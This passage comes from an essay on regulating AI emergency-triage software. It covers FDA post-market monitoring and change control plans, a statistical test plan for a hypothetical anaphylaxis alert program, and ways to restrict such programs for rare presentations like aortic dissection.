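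In its discussion paper, the FDA considers accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, because monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The exchange may well be a good one for common conditions, but a single hospital would learn very little from monitoring rare emergencies. At the American rate, a department with 80,000 visits a year sees between six and seven dissections. A program that missed a quarter of them would miss one or two a year, and a program that missed 5% would miss one about every three years. The hospital would need years to tell the two programs apart, while missed diagnoses harmed patients.

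A company whose product ran in 100 such departments could pool about 13 dissections a week, enough to notice a serious problem within months. Pooling only works if hospitals also find the cases that were missed by linking visits to later admissions, scans and death certificates. Monitoring should therefore add to a minimum test before release, not replace it.

Updates need a similar rule. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a company describes future changes to its AI in advance. Such a plan could require each new version to pass the hidden test for every listed emergency. This is especially important for products built on another company's language model, because the supplier can change the model without involving the device maker.

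### A test plan for anaphylaxis

The table illustrates a possible test for a hypothetical program that reads every emergency patient's triage note and first vital signs and alerts staff to possible anaphylaxis. Clinicians would have to decide which presentations to include and what error rates are acceptable.

| Patients | Changes to each record | Number of patients | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
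| Anaphylaxis with skin signs | Abbreviations, typing errors, different order of facts, a relative who blames anxiety | 181 | At most 4 missed with the original record, and at most 11 missed in at least one version |
| Anaphylaxis without skin signs, mainly trouble breathing | The same, plus a mention of long-standing asthma | 181 | The same |
| Anaphylaxis without skin signs, mainly collapse or vomiting | The same, plus a mention of earlier fainting | 181 | The same |
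| Similar conditions, such as hives alone, asthma or a panic attack | The same | 50 of each | None, but report false alerts for each condition |
| Consecutive visits without anaphylaxis | None | 3,000 | At most 20 false alerts |

If a system misses four of 181 patients, we can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is above 95%. If it misses 11, we can be equally confident that its sensitivity is above 90%. The second limit is looser because it applies to robust error. Twenty false alerts in 3,000 visits support a false-alert rate below one in 100, at the same confidence level.

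The tester would prepare 20 versions of each record in advance, so the three anaphylaxis groups would produce about 11,000 altered records. Clinicians couldn't read them all, but they could approve each type of change and check a sample of the results. The tester would then run an adaptive search of up to 100 further attempts per patient. A fixed pass mark makes little sense for this search, because the number of failures it finds depends partly on how strong it is, but the developer should have to fix or explain each failure.

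A smaller test would be cheaper but would reject many good programs. A program with a true sensitivity of 99% in all three groups would have an 89% chance of staying within the limit of four misses in every group. If each group had only 59 patients and the rule allowed no misses, its chance of passing would fall to 17%. In its draft, the FDA also prefers two-sided confidence intervals, which would somewhat raise the number of patients needed.

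The groups without skin signs are the hardest to fill. At the Thai hospital's rate, finding 362 such patients would take eight years of records from about 12 hospitals of that size, assuming the two groups are equally common. Diagnosis codes would miss some of them, so testers could also search for patients who received epinephrine. The test would still leave out patients whose reaction nobody recognised, which would probably make it somewhat easier than real practice.

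The false-alert limit looks workable. A department with 28,000 visits a year, like the Thai one, would get at most 280 false alerts, or five or six a week. It would also get about 77 correct alerts, so roughly one alert in five would be correct. A hospital that ran similar programs for other emergencies would need a stricter limit for each.

Testing a chatbot would require a different version of this plan, because a chatbot can ask what the patient ate. The tester would have to prepare answers to likely questions and decide which facts the patient volunteers.

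### When the cases can't be found

Some presentations will remain too rare to test properly. The FDA notes that poor results in a subgroup may narrow the population for which a device is suitable. It also cautions that disclosing a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it.

A restriction on which patients the program is used for has to depend on something staff know when the patient arrives. A nurse can't follow a label that excludes patients with a painless dissection, because nobody knows which patients have one before they are diagnosed. A hospital could instead use the program only for patients with chest pain, and leave patients who faint or have a weak leg to the usual procedure.

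Hospitals could also restrict the program to making a case more urgent, never less urgent, as they do with the dissection program BriefCase-Triage. A missed patient would then get the same care as without the program, provided staff don't treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. A study of staff working with and without the program could check whether they do. Simple rules can add protection, such as an automatic alert for low blood pressure soon after contact with a known allergen.

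If a program can lower urgency or send patients home, a clinician should first examine any patient of a kind the program hasn't been tested on. How much this check helps depends on whether staff and the program miss the same patients. Suppose staff miss one dissection in six, as in southern Sweden, and a program misses one in four. If their errors are independent, both will miss about 4% of dissections. If the program misses every patient the staff miss, both will miss 17%, the same share that staff miss alone. A hospital could estimate the overlap by running the program on the records of dissections its own staff missed.
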